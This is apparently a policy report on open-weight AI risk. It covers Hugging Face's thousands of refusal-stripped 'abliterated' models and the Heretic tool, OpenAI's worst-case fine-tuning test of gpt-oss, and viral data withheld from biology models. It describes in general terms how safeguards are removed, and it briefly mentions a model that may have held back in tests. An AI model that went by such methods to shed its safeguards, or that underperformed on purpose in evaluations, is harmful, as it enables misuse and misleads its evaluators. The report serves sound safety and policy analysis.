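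Gwern argues that there is an economic incentive to remove people from AI-assisted work, partly because they slow it down. If a person takes up a share h of the time a process needs, a faster AI can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/h. For example, if a researcher spends an hour checking each hour of the AI's work, even an instantaneous AI would only double the output. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so removing them becomes more attractive. The person may eventually make the results worse as well. In chess played by humans and computers together, the human partners at first improved on the computer's choices, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

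People also want results more than advice. A driver uses a map to get somewhere, and an investor wants profits rather than a good recommendation. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, "but the pressure will always be there".

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose what to read, run an experiment and decide how long to think. It can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. In practice, this holds only if the agent has learned when acting is a mistake.

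The economic argument has held up well. Davidson and colleagues note that AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 set itself tasks and carry them out with internet access, was the top trending project on the software site GitHub in April 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before. AI developers now sell their own agents, including Claude Code and Codex. On OpenRouter, agents' share of all tokens rose from a small fraction to about three-quarters within a year. Token counts overstate agents' share of the work, since an agent may use thousands of times as many tokens as a person asking a question, but agent use has clearly grown.

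METR notes, however, that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, often checking on the agent's work. Many profitable AI systems also remain tools, such as Bridgewater's document sorter, which doesn't need to take actions.

The strongest form of the intelligence argument has held up less well, because today's agents get much of their ability from pre-training on fixed text, which involves no action. A scaffold lets them use that ability to act. Acting helps them on many tasks, since a model that can run its own code can find and fix its mistakes. AISI found that extra computation helped most on this kind of work and little where feedback was weak or absent.

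That suggests people will stay involved longest in research where only an expert can tell whether a result is right. In much research, the person's role is to check the agent's results. A team loses little by letting an agent make a thousand attempts overnight if software can do the checking. Otherwise, removing the expert saves time but leaves nobody to pick out the right answer. Agents should therefore take over programming and formal mathematics well before medicine, although a company in a hurry may remove the expert anyway.

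A developer can't reliably keep a model as a tool by giving it no means to act, because anyone with access to a capable model can write software that turns its text into actions. AutoGPT did this with GPT-4 and didn't need to change the model or get past a refusal. The developer can watch for such use only if it hosts the model.

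## Hugging Face: what the public record of modified models shows

Outsiders can't see what a company or a criminal does with a downloaded model, but many people who modify open-weight models publish the results. Most use Hugging Face, where anyone can count the modified models and read their makers' descriptions. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their refusals removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer.

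### How people publish and trace a modified model

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a page that holds its files. The uploader gives the repository a name, tags and usually a description. Uploaders who have removed a model's refusals often put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the name so that others can find the model.

Abliteration edits a model's parameters directly instead of training it on new examples. It grew out of a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part makes the model answer much more readily. Others get a similar result by fine-tuning a model on examples that contain no refusals. Both methods restore suppressed abilities but not withheld ones.

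After one person removes a model's refusals, someone else usually repackages it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security firm 10a Labs, found at least 1,055 accounts that removed refusals and 1,011 that repackaged the results. Only 24 per cent of the accounts that removed refusals also repackaged models. Repackagers mostly compress models by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A typical modified model has about 8 billion parameters and takes up 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Another user may then add the compressed copy to Ollama, a separate library from which a programmer can install a model with a single command.

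Researchers trace a copy to its parent using its name, its tags and the configuration files that describe its structure. This usually works, but some uploaders conceal the parent or leave it out, and Garcia and colleagues could not identify the origin of 6.3 per cent of the repositories they found. Lin, Li and colleagues relied less on labels in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). They mapped how models on the site descend from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression, and trained software to recognise modified models from their place in this network. They started with a small set of known examples and found about 11,000 modified models.

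### What happens to a limit as people copy the copies

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested how well the modifications work by giving 50 unsafe requests, such as one for a phishing script, to 20 modified models and five originals. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average and the originals with 19.2 per cent. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. GPT-5 judged the responses and agreed with Sokhansanj's own verdicts on 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300. A response counted as compliance if it answered at least part of the request, so the scores don't measure whether a phishing script would have fooled anyone.

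Compression did not bring the refusals back. The second most compliant model in the test was a compressed copy that used 5 bits per parameter. Merging, which blends the parameters of several models, can weaken a limit further. The most compliant model was a merge. Sokhansanj also tested one of the models blended into it, which refused more often.

A model's limits can also weaken without anyone intending it. One of the five original models was a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. It complied with 39 per cent of the unsafe requests, while none of the other originals complied with more than 18 per cent.

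Copies can lose other protections too. Some developers require people to log in before downloading a model, but Sokhansanj notes that third parties who host a copy often don't. The developer then has no record of who downloaded that copy.

### Growth, parents and downloads

Researchers and journalists have counted modified models in different ways. The May 2026 figure comes from an NPR report, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

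| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets for removing refusals | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
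| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | over 6,500 |

The total did not necessarily fall between March and July 2026. Garcia and colleagues searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published, and had GPT-5 sort the results. Stokel-Walker's figure covers only three labels, so it probably misses many models that the earlier study would have included.

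WYSU's figure for abliterated models was about ten times the 2024 figure of 600. Some of that growth came from people switching from fine-tuning to abliteration, which was new in 2024. Garcia and colleagues give a better measure because they counted original modified models made by any method. People published about 89 of these a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months.

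The main reason for the jump was probably Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of how a model works inside, but with Heretic it takes a line or two of instructions and as little as a few minutes. In its first month the program accounted for more than half of new originals, and the number of accounts producing them has since grown from about 640 to 1,055. Sokhansanj had seen growth slow in the summer of 2025, before Heretic came out, and attributed this to a shortage of notable new models to modify.

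Meta's Llama is the most common parent in Sokhansanj's data, with 4,386 repositories, about half the total. Qwen's share rose from 16.6 per cent before March 2025 to 32.1 per cent afterwards. In the data from Garcia and colleagues, Chinese models were the parents of 1 per cent of new repositories in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent.

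Garcia and colleagues think people modify Qwen because it is widely used, not because they prefer Chinese models. If so, a large number of modified versions is little evidence that the original model's safeguards were weak. The share of Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but the fall may similarly reflect popularity, if people lost interest in Phi.

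By September 2025 people had downloaded the modified models in Sokhansanj's data 43.1 million times. Five of the 1,303 accounts received 60.6 per cent of those downloads. For comparison, a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The modified models made up only about 0.4 per cent of the more than 2 million models on the site.

It is less clear how much the compressed copies matter. Garcia and colleagues treat compression as the step that makes a modified model usable, but in Sokhansanj's data compressed copies made up 47.5 per cent of repositories and only 10.1 per cent of downloads. That share is probably too low. Sokhansanj counted a model as uncompressed if its page didn't mention compression, and the account with the most downloads, over a fifth of the total, is the one that Garcia and colleagues identify as the largest repackager.

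Programmers seem to choose what is easy to install. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a modified model. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic appeared, around the time Ollama matured, and 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions. Businesses also take part. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned its own uncensored version of a Mistral model, and other users then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

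### What Hugging Face bans and what it removes

According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy doesn't clearly cover a model that has merely been modified to stop refusing requests, because the person who modified it may not have intended any of those uses.

In early October 2026 the company took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other modified models by the same maker stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which users can download only after accepting certain conditions. Models that other people had marketed for attacks also stayed up. The creators of one say it generated working ransomware and programs that record keystrokes when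 they tested it. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the rest.

The company may act mainly on complaints, since it can hardly examine every model on the site, but that is a guess. A rule about purpose is easy to get around if the company judges purpose by the description, because the maker can upload the same file under a blander name and the model will be just as capable. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts when Anthropic tested it in September. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

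Garcia and colleagues argue that removing an original model from Hugging Face achieves little, because compressed copies remain on other accounts and on Ollama. Action against a few large repackagers would do more, as three accounts had made 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, though Garcia and colleagues don't say whether the company or the owner removed it. Closing such accounts would also hurt people who have nothing to do with modified models, since at least one of the three mostly compresses ordinary ones.

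Enforcement also looks weak for image-generating apps. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined such apps on Hugging Face and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These apps run on Hugging Face's site, where the company could detect the abuse.

### Nvidia's purchase

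On 3 September, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require customers to use Nvidia's hardware. Huang also said Nvidia's engineering could help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026).

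Nvidia could pay for more moderators, and it has a bigger reputation to lose if a criminal uses a model from its own site. But it also sells the chips people run these models on, and it describes itself as the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face. It therefore profits when many people download and adapt models, and a strict policy might send some of them elsewhere. The October removal came a month after the announcement, but there is no evidence that Nvidia was involved.

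### What the counts leave out

The labels miss some modified models and include others that don't belong. An uploader who wants to avoid attention can leave out the words that would identify a model as modified. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which is one of the main uses of open-weight models, but a model made for role-play may still refuse everything the original did. Garcia and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard 30 per cent of their search results as irrelevant, but no human checked its decisions. Duplicates are an even bigger problem, because two-thirds of their 12,360 repositories are compressed copies of models already on the site.

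Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model, and someone who runs one on rented computers may download it again each time they start a new machine. One download can also serve thousands of people. Garcia and colleagues found 110 applications that mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where a single operator can offer a modified model to anyone who opens a chat.

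Nobody can count the modified models that people keep private. EdgeRunner disclosed its work on military refusals, but an army or a criminal gang would have little reason to do so. The public record therefore probably overrepresents hobbyists, who gain from an audience, relative to organisations that gain from secrecy. Hugging Face's record also leaves out models posted only on other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

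Publishing a modified model doesn't in itself harm anyone. Garcia and colleagues classified 25 per cent of the GitHub applications as explicitly malicious, using a broad definition that covers tools for hacking and fraud as well as any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. They called the rest ambiguous. The applications average about seven stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) each, so many may have hardly any users.

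Reports of misuse are mostly anecdotes. WYSU mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive it would take to destroy a building, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. These cases show that some dangerous people want such models, but not how much the models helped them. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, urges the UK to clarify its investigatory powers "before criminal use becomes routine", which implies that it isn't routine yet.

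### The case for open weights

Governments and researchers worry about open weights mainly because developers lose control of them. The *International AI Safety Report* raises this concern but acknowledges that open weights benefit research and organisations with little money, according to ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI safety report flags escalating threats*. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, warns that open-source AI is increasingly spreading to terrorists and other malicious non-state groups, and that policy has not kept pace.

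*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a project UNIDIR began that year to find out, among other things, whether existing arms control could help. Arms control would be hard to apply to AI models. Inspectors can count missiles and look for enrichment plants, but a 16-gigabyte model file fits on a memory stick and can be copied for free.

Supporters of open weights can point to security work. An analyst who studies malicious software needs a model that will discuss it, and police may want one to simulate a terrorist attack. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, sees obvious risks in distributing unrestricted models freely but accepts that they are effective tools for professionals looking for vulnerabilities (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). A verified-access scheme such as OpenAI's can meet some of this need, but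 only for people whom the company approves and who are willing to send it their data.

Research is another reason, because scientists can't study what makes a model refuse without access to its internals. Arditi's discovery came from this kind of study, but it also gave people a cheap way to remove refusals. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" and would like to see research into ways of customising a model without removing all its safeguards.

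The broadest argument is about dependence on a few suppliers. Huang points out that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training their own. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". The Pentagon's disputes with its suppliers give this argument some weight, since they show that a company can refuse to sell even a government what it wants.

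These are good arguments for releasing a model's parameters, at least while its abilities are modest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would permit release only with credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. This test seems reasonable, but it will be harder to pass as models improve, because a developer must account for what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals.

The same arguments do less to justify hosting ready-made copies without refusals for anyone to download. A security researcher who has the original model and a free tool can make such a copy in minutes, so taking the public ones down would do little to hinder that researcher or a determined criminal. But as Woodward points out, a platform offering these models to everyone differs from criminals removing safeguards for themselves. A takedown would mainly affect people who want an unrestricted model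 but wouldn't go to the trouble of making one.

Hugging Face could also leave these models up but require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading them, as some uploaders already do. That would keep the models available for legitimate work and give investigators a record to start from. It would not affect copies already downloaded. Weidmann is also working to keep Heretic available if platforms such as Hugging Face act against abliterated models.

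## gpt-oss: OpenAI's test of worst-case modification before release

Before publishing a model's parameters, a developer can modify the model as aggressively as it can to try to find out what deployers will be able to do with it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they removed the larger model's refusals, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result.

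Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Anyone can now remove refusals in minutes, so that figure is a poor guide to what a determined deployer could do. Tse and colleagues add that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger, which makes ordinary refusal tests more misleading over time.

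### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It ran the worst-case test only in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss was far from dangerous at self-improvement and that some extra training would not change this.

The framework rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

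Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This team could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The budget is generous, given that the original training run would cost about $4 million, assuming a price of $2 for each of the 2.1 million chip-hours reported in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

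The researchers used reinforcement learning in two stages. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on computer security, with a browser and a command line.

OpenAI compared the results with those of its o3, a leading hosted model at the time. For biology, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent an attacker who had used prompts to get past the hosted model's limits. It also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not train the Chinese models further.

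### What the modified model could do

The main biology tests covered the planning of a biological attack and the practical knowledge needed to get laboratory work right.

| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | about 20% | above | below | about level |
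| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below | 1 point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long answers because it refused every question. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals, which restored a suppressed ability, and from adding a browser. OpenAI had also tried to keep some knowledge out of the model by filtering hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. The halving seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without it.

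The one-point lead over o3 comes from a near-final version of the model. In the model card's results for the released version, o3 is ahead on hands-on knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts that gap at 1.2 points. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

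The extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text, the modified model scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on a network without help. The modified model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

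OpenAI based the release on two findings. The first, from its internal Safety Advisory Group, was that the modified model had not reached High in either area. The second was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the modified gpt-oss. The exception was the test on unpublished procedures, arguably the most realistic of the four because nobody can look up the answers. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological risk.

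### How far below "High" the model was

SecureBio, the evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. The test on unpublished procedures came from these recommendations.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and considers that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its urgent ones. Its main remaining objection is that OpenAI has never published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning.

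The choice of threshold can decide the result. On the multiple-choice test, every model scored above 63 per cent, the score of a strong individual expert, but none scored above 80 per cent, the score experts reached when their most common answer to each question was used. An outsider can't tell which of these scores, if either, is the threshold.

A model that performs below o3 can also still be close to the High threshold. METR describes o3 itself as close to that threshold, since it had already beaten experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using at the time. OpenAI was also treating ChatGPT agent, another of its hosted products, as High in biology by July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss.

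METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

### An allowance for later improvement

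The case for release on safety grounds can be written as a rule:

release only if present ability + allowance for later improvement < danger threshold.

Present ability here means the most the developer can get out of the model by modifying it today. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most anyone could get from its parameters, and set lower thresholds for it than for a hosted model. The allowance for what deployers will add later is the "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues recommended.

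Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Model as released | 30 |
| After the developer's worst-case modification | 48 |
| One year later, with a better scaffold | 55 |
| With better data for fine-tuning as well | 59 |
| With cheaper computation, allowing more attempts | 62 |

On the day of release, the modified model is 12 points below the line. A year later it is over the line, although the downloaded file is the same. A developer who had allowed 10 points for later improvement would have released the model, and one who had allowed 15 would have held it back.

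With a hosted model, the developer could respond by adding a filter or limiting access to approved users, but it can't change or recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, since the developer can still release the weights later. In the meantime, though, hospitals and researchers go without the model.

Wallace and colleagues don't put a figure on the allowance, but some of their results suggest it could be small. Combining answers from several copies of the model by vote did not improve its biology scores, and none of the extra methods they tried in cybersecurity added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. Needing that many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed on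 a live system.

But they also list reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their scaffolds were simple, their training data was limited, and they did not try combining gpt-oss with other models or restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out. A better scaffold might also fix the failures they saw in cybersecurity, such as poor time management. The allowance should probably be larger than their experiments suggest.

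Developers could measure part of the allowance instead of guessing it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests offering a model first as a hosted service, then with hosted fine-tuning, and publishing the parameters only if the evidence supports release. During the hosted stages, the developer can see what outsiders achieve and can still withdraw access.

The danger threshold can also move. If software companies fix their vulnerabilities faster, or DNA suppliers screen orders more carefully, society can tolerate a more capable model. Tse and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable in another. A developer who counts on this is assuming that defences will improve faster than the tools for misusing the model.

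### Comparing each release with the last

OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss added little to existing models is about marginal risk, the risk a release creates beyond what is already available. If a would-be poisoner can already download a model that scores 50, another with the same score gives him little new. Holding it back would mainly hurt legitimate users.

Because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next, small gains can add up to a dangerous level of capability. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50, the danger threshold is 60, and developers consider a gain of 3 points insignificant. The next four releases could score 53, 56, 59 and 62. Every developer could truthfully report that its model added little, even though the fourth model would be dangerous.

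The models OpenAI used as a baseline for gpt-oss changed during testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which generally did worse than the modified gpt-oss in SecureBio's tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Meta soon used gpt-oss as a baseline for its own release. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it justified releasing a programming model partly by showing that the model was no more dangerous than three existing open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b.

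Test scores can also fail to reflect a change in risk, because a model that matches existing ones on ability can still add risk if it is much cheaper or easier to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short security tasks. On the tasks that both could solve every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end chip, which makes it convenient for small organizations, including clinics and criminal groups.

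Considering marginal risk still has some merit. If cautious developers hold back models that add almost no risk beyond that of existing models, deployers will use models from less cautious developers. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b showed undesirable tendencies much less often than most open-weight models, so a deployer who switched to it and kept its limits in place might well end up with a safer product.

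Marginal risk is useful for comparing two models below the danger threshold, but it can't replace the threshold. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that a series of small steps could take open-weight models to High without any single release standing out. OpenAI did check its model against a threshold, but outsiders could not see the threshold.

### Uses outside the two areas

A low score in biology and cybersecurity does not show what deployers could do with gpt-oss in surveillance, fraud or war. EdgeRunner later turned the smaller model into a military assistant and removed most of its refusals, a use that OpenAI's worst-case test had not covered. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that the framework does not call for tests of whether a model could help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

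Biology and cybersecurity are sensible places to start because no developer can test everything and a single successful attack in either field could do enormous damage. But OpenAI's conclusion is narrower than a claim that gpt-oss is safe to modify.

The test also left out some groups that might modify the model for biology. METR points out that it did not cover a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for ordinary research and then publishes the result. Such a company might have more money and better data than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and it could unintentionally make the model more dangerous. A government laboratory could also spend far more than OpenAI assumed.

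### Comparable tests in 2026

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that developers alone decide whether to release an open-weight model, and that they have no shared standards for doing so. As a result, their practices varied in 2026.

Thinking Machines, which sold Bridgewater its training service, took an approach similar to OpenAI's when it released a model called Inkling in July. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking. Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research also tested the model. Thinking Machines concluded that even without refusals, Inkling was no more dangerous than existing open-weight models.

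This test seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but doesn't describe training the model to be better at biology or hacking. It reports its conclusions on these dangers in words rather than scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the comparison was. It also relied mainly on marginal risk, while acknowledging that a model could add risk by making existing abilities easier to use. Inkling's size is one practical obstacle for small groups, since even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

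Meta did not run a worst-case test on Code World Model, which it first described in 2025. In its May 2026 report, Meta assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and it leaves malicious fine-tuning for future work. That assumption is hard to defend because free software can remove refusals, and one expert can publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

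According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then wider access followed, and Z.AI published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. They call worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release, but they give no such results for GLM-5.3. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how another developer, Reflection, tested a method for removing abilities from models. Reflection attacked small public models, rather than one it was about to release, to see whether the removed abilities would come back.

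### Checking OpenAI's forecast

OpenAI in effect predicted that even a skilled and well-funded attacker would not get gpt-oss-120b to High. To check this properly, someone would have to modify the model with the best current tools, repeat OpenAI's tests and compare the scores with OpenAI's thresholds. An outsider could do only part of this, because some of the tests are private and the thresholds are unpublished. A successful attacker would also be unlikely to announce it.

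Later results provide only indirect evidence about the forecast. Meta gave the unmodified gpt-oss-120b ten attempts at each of 40 professional security challenges, and the model solved 11. It did not fully break into any of ten practice machines. This fits OpenAI's view that the model is a weak hacker, but Meta used a simple scaffold and suspected that the model was sometimes holding back. EdgeRunner studied the smaller model and a different subject.

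The forecast may also matter less in late 2026 because attackers have better models to start from. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated its hosted model GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in this area. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-5.6 Sol around the end of 2026, although AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not be able to repeat the latest jumps in ability.

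Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High capability threshold. A developer that applied OpenAI's test honestly would then have to keep such a model's weights private or find a limit that survives modification.

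## Withholding training data: the biology models Evo 2 and ESM-2

A developer that wants a limit to hold even after the model is modified can leave the relevant data out of training, so that the model never learns the information. Several developers of biology models have withheld data on viruses for this reason. In October 2026, researchers who tested the approach on protein models reported that it worked, but that undoing it cost at most about $80 in computing.

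Biology models learn from DNA or proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. DNA is a long string of four chemical "letters", and a genome model learns to predict each letter from the ones before it. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and many protein models learn by filling in hidden amino acids. A model that does this well has learned some of the patterns that make living things work, so it can help predict whether a mutation will cause disease or propose a new sequence for scientists to test. Users mostly give these models sequences rather than requests in words, so a developer can't simply train them to decline.

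### What Evo 2 leaves out

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, released the genome model Evo 2 in February 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities. The model learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and people, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. Anyone can download the parameters, the code and the training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that researchers have used the model to study genetic risks for Alzheimer's disease and harmful mutations in farm animals.

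Evo 2's developers left its training data without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants, but kept viruses that infect only bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they did not want an open model to spread the ability to design viruses that make people ill.

Their checks suggested that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses, and its estimates of how mutations affect human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it generate viral proteins, the results were effectively random. But Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

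Some other developers have taken similar precautions. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model of viral genomes, notes that the developers of the open-weight protein model ESM3-open filtered viral sequences out of its training data. The website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't accept certain viral proteins. Most developers do much less. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, cite an estimate that developers tested fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases for biological risks beforehand.

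### Why legitimate users may want the ability back

Many people who want a model that works well on human viruses are trying to protect patients from them. A vaccine designer, for example, needs to know which part of a virus the immune system should learn to recognise. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that limiting a model's abilities with viruses may slow this work, and that the delay would matter most in a pandemic.

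Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so their designers also need to predict how changes to a virus will affect it. Makers of diagnostic tests want to know which parts of a virus are unlikely to mutate, because tests aimed at those parts will work for longer. Vets and plant breeders have similar needs, and Evo 2's training data excludes the viruses they study too.

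A laboratory can switch to a specialist model instead of modifying Evo 2, much as AI Dungeon's players switched to NovelAI. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents one such model, LucaVirus, built for virology, and argues that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of general biology models in that field.

### Adding an ability the developer permits

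Fine-tuning a biology model doesn't necessarily undo a limit. Arc's own researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. Stanford University (2026) says the work could lead to new antibiotics.

The researchers trained the model further on thousands of related bacteriophage genomes. They tested 285 designs in the laboratory, and 16 reproduced and slowed the growth of the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Evo 2's original training data already included bacteriophage genomes, so this fine-tuning strengthened an ability its developers had chosen to give it.

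To restore the withheld ability, a deployer would use the same technique with different data. The bacteriophage work therefore worried some biosecurity specialists, even though the viruses can't infect people. Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not", according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* (2026). They want developers to keep excluding sensitive viruses from training, and they oppose using AI to generate the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants.

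### Training models with and without viral proteins

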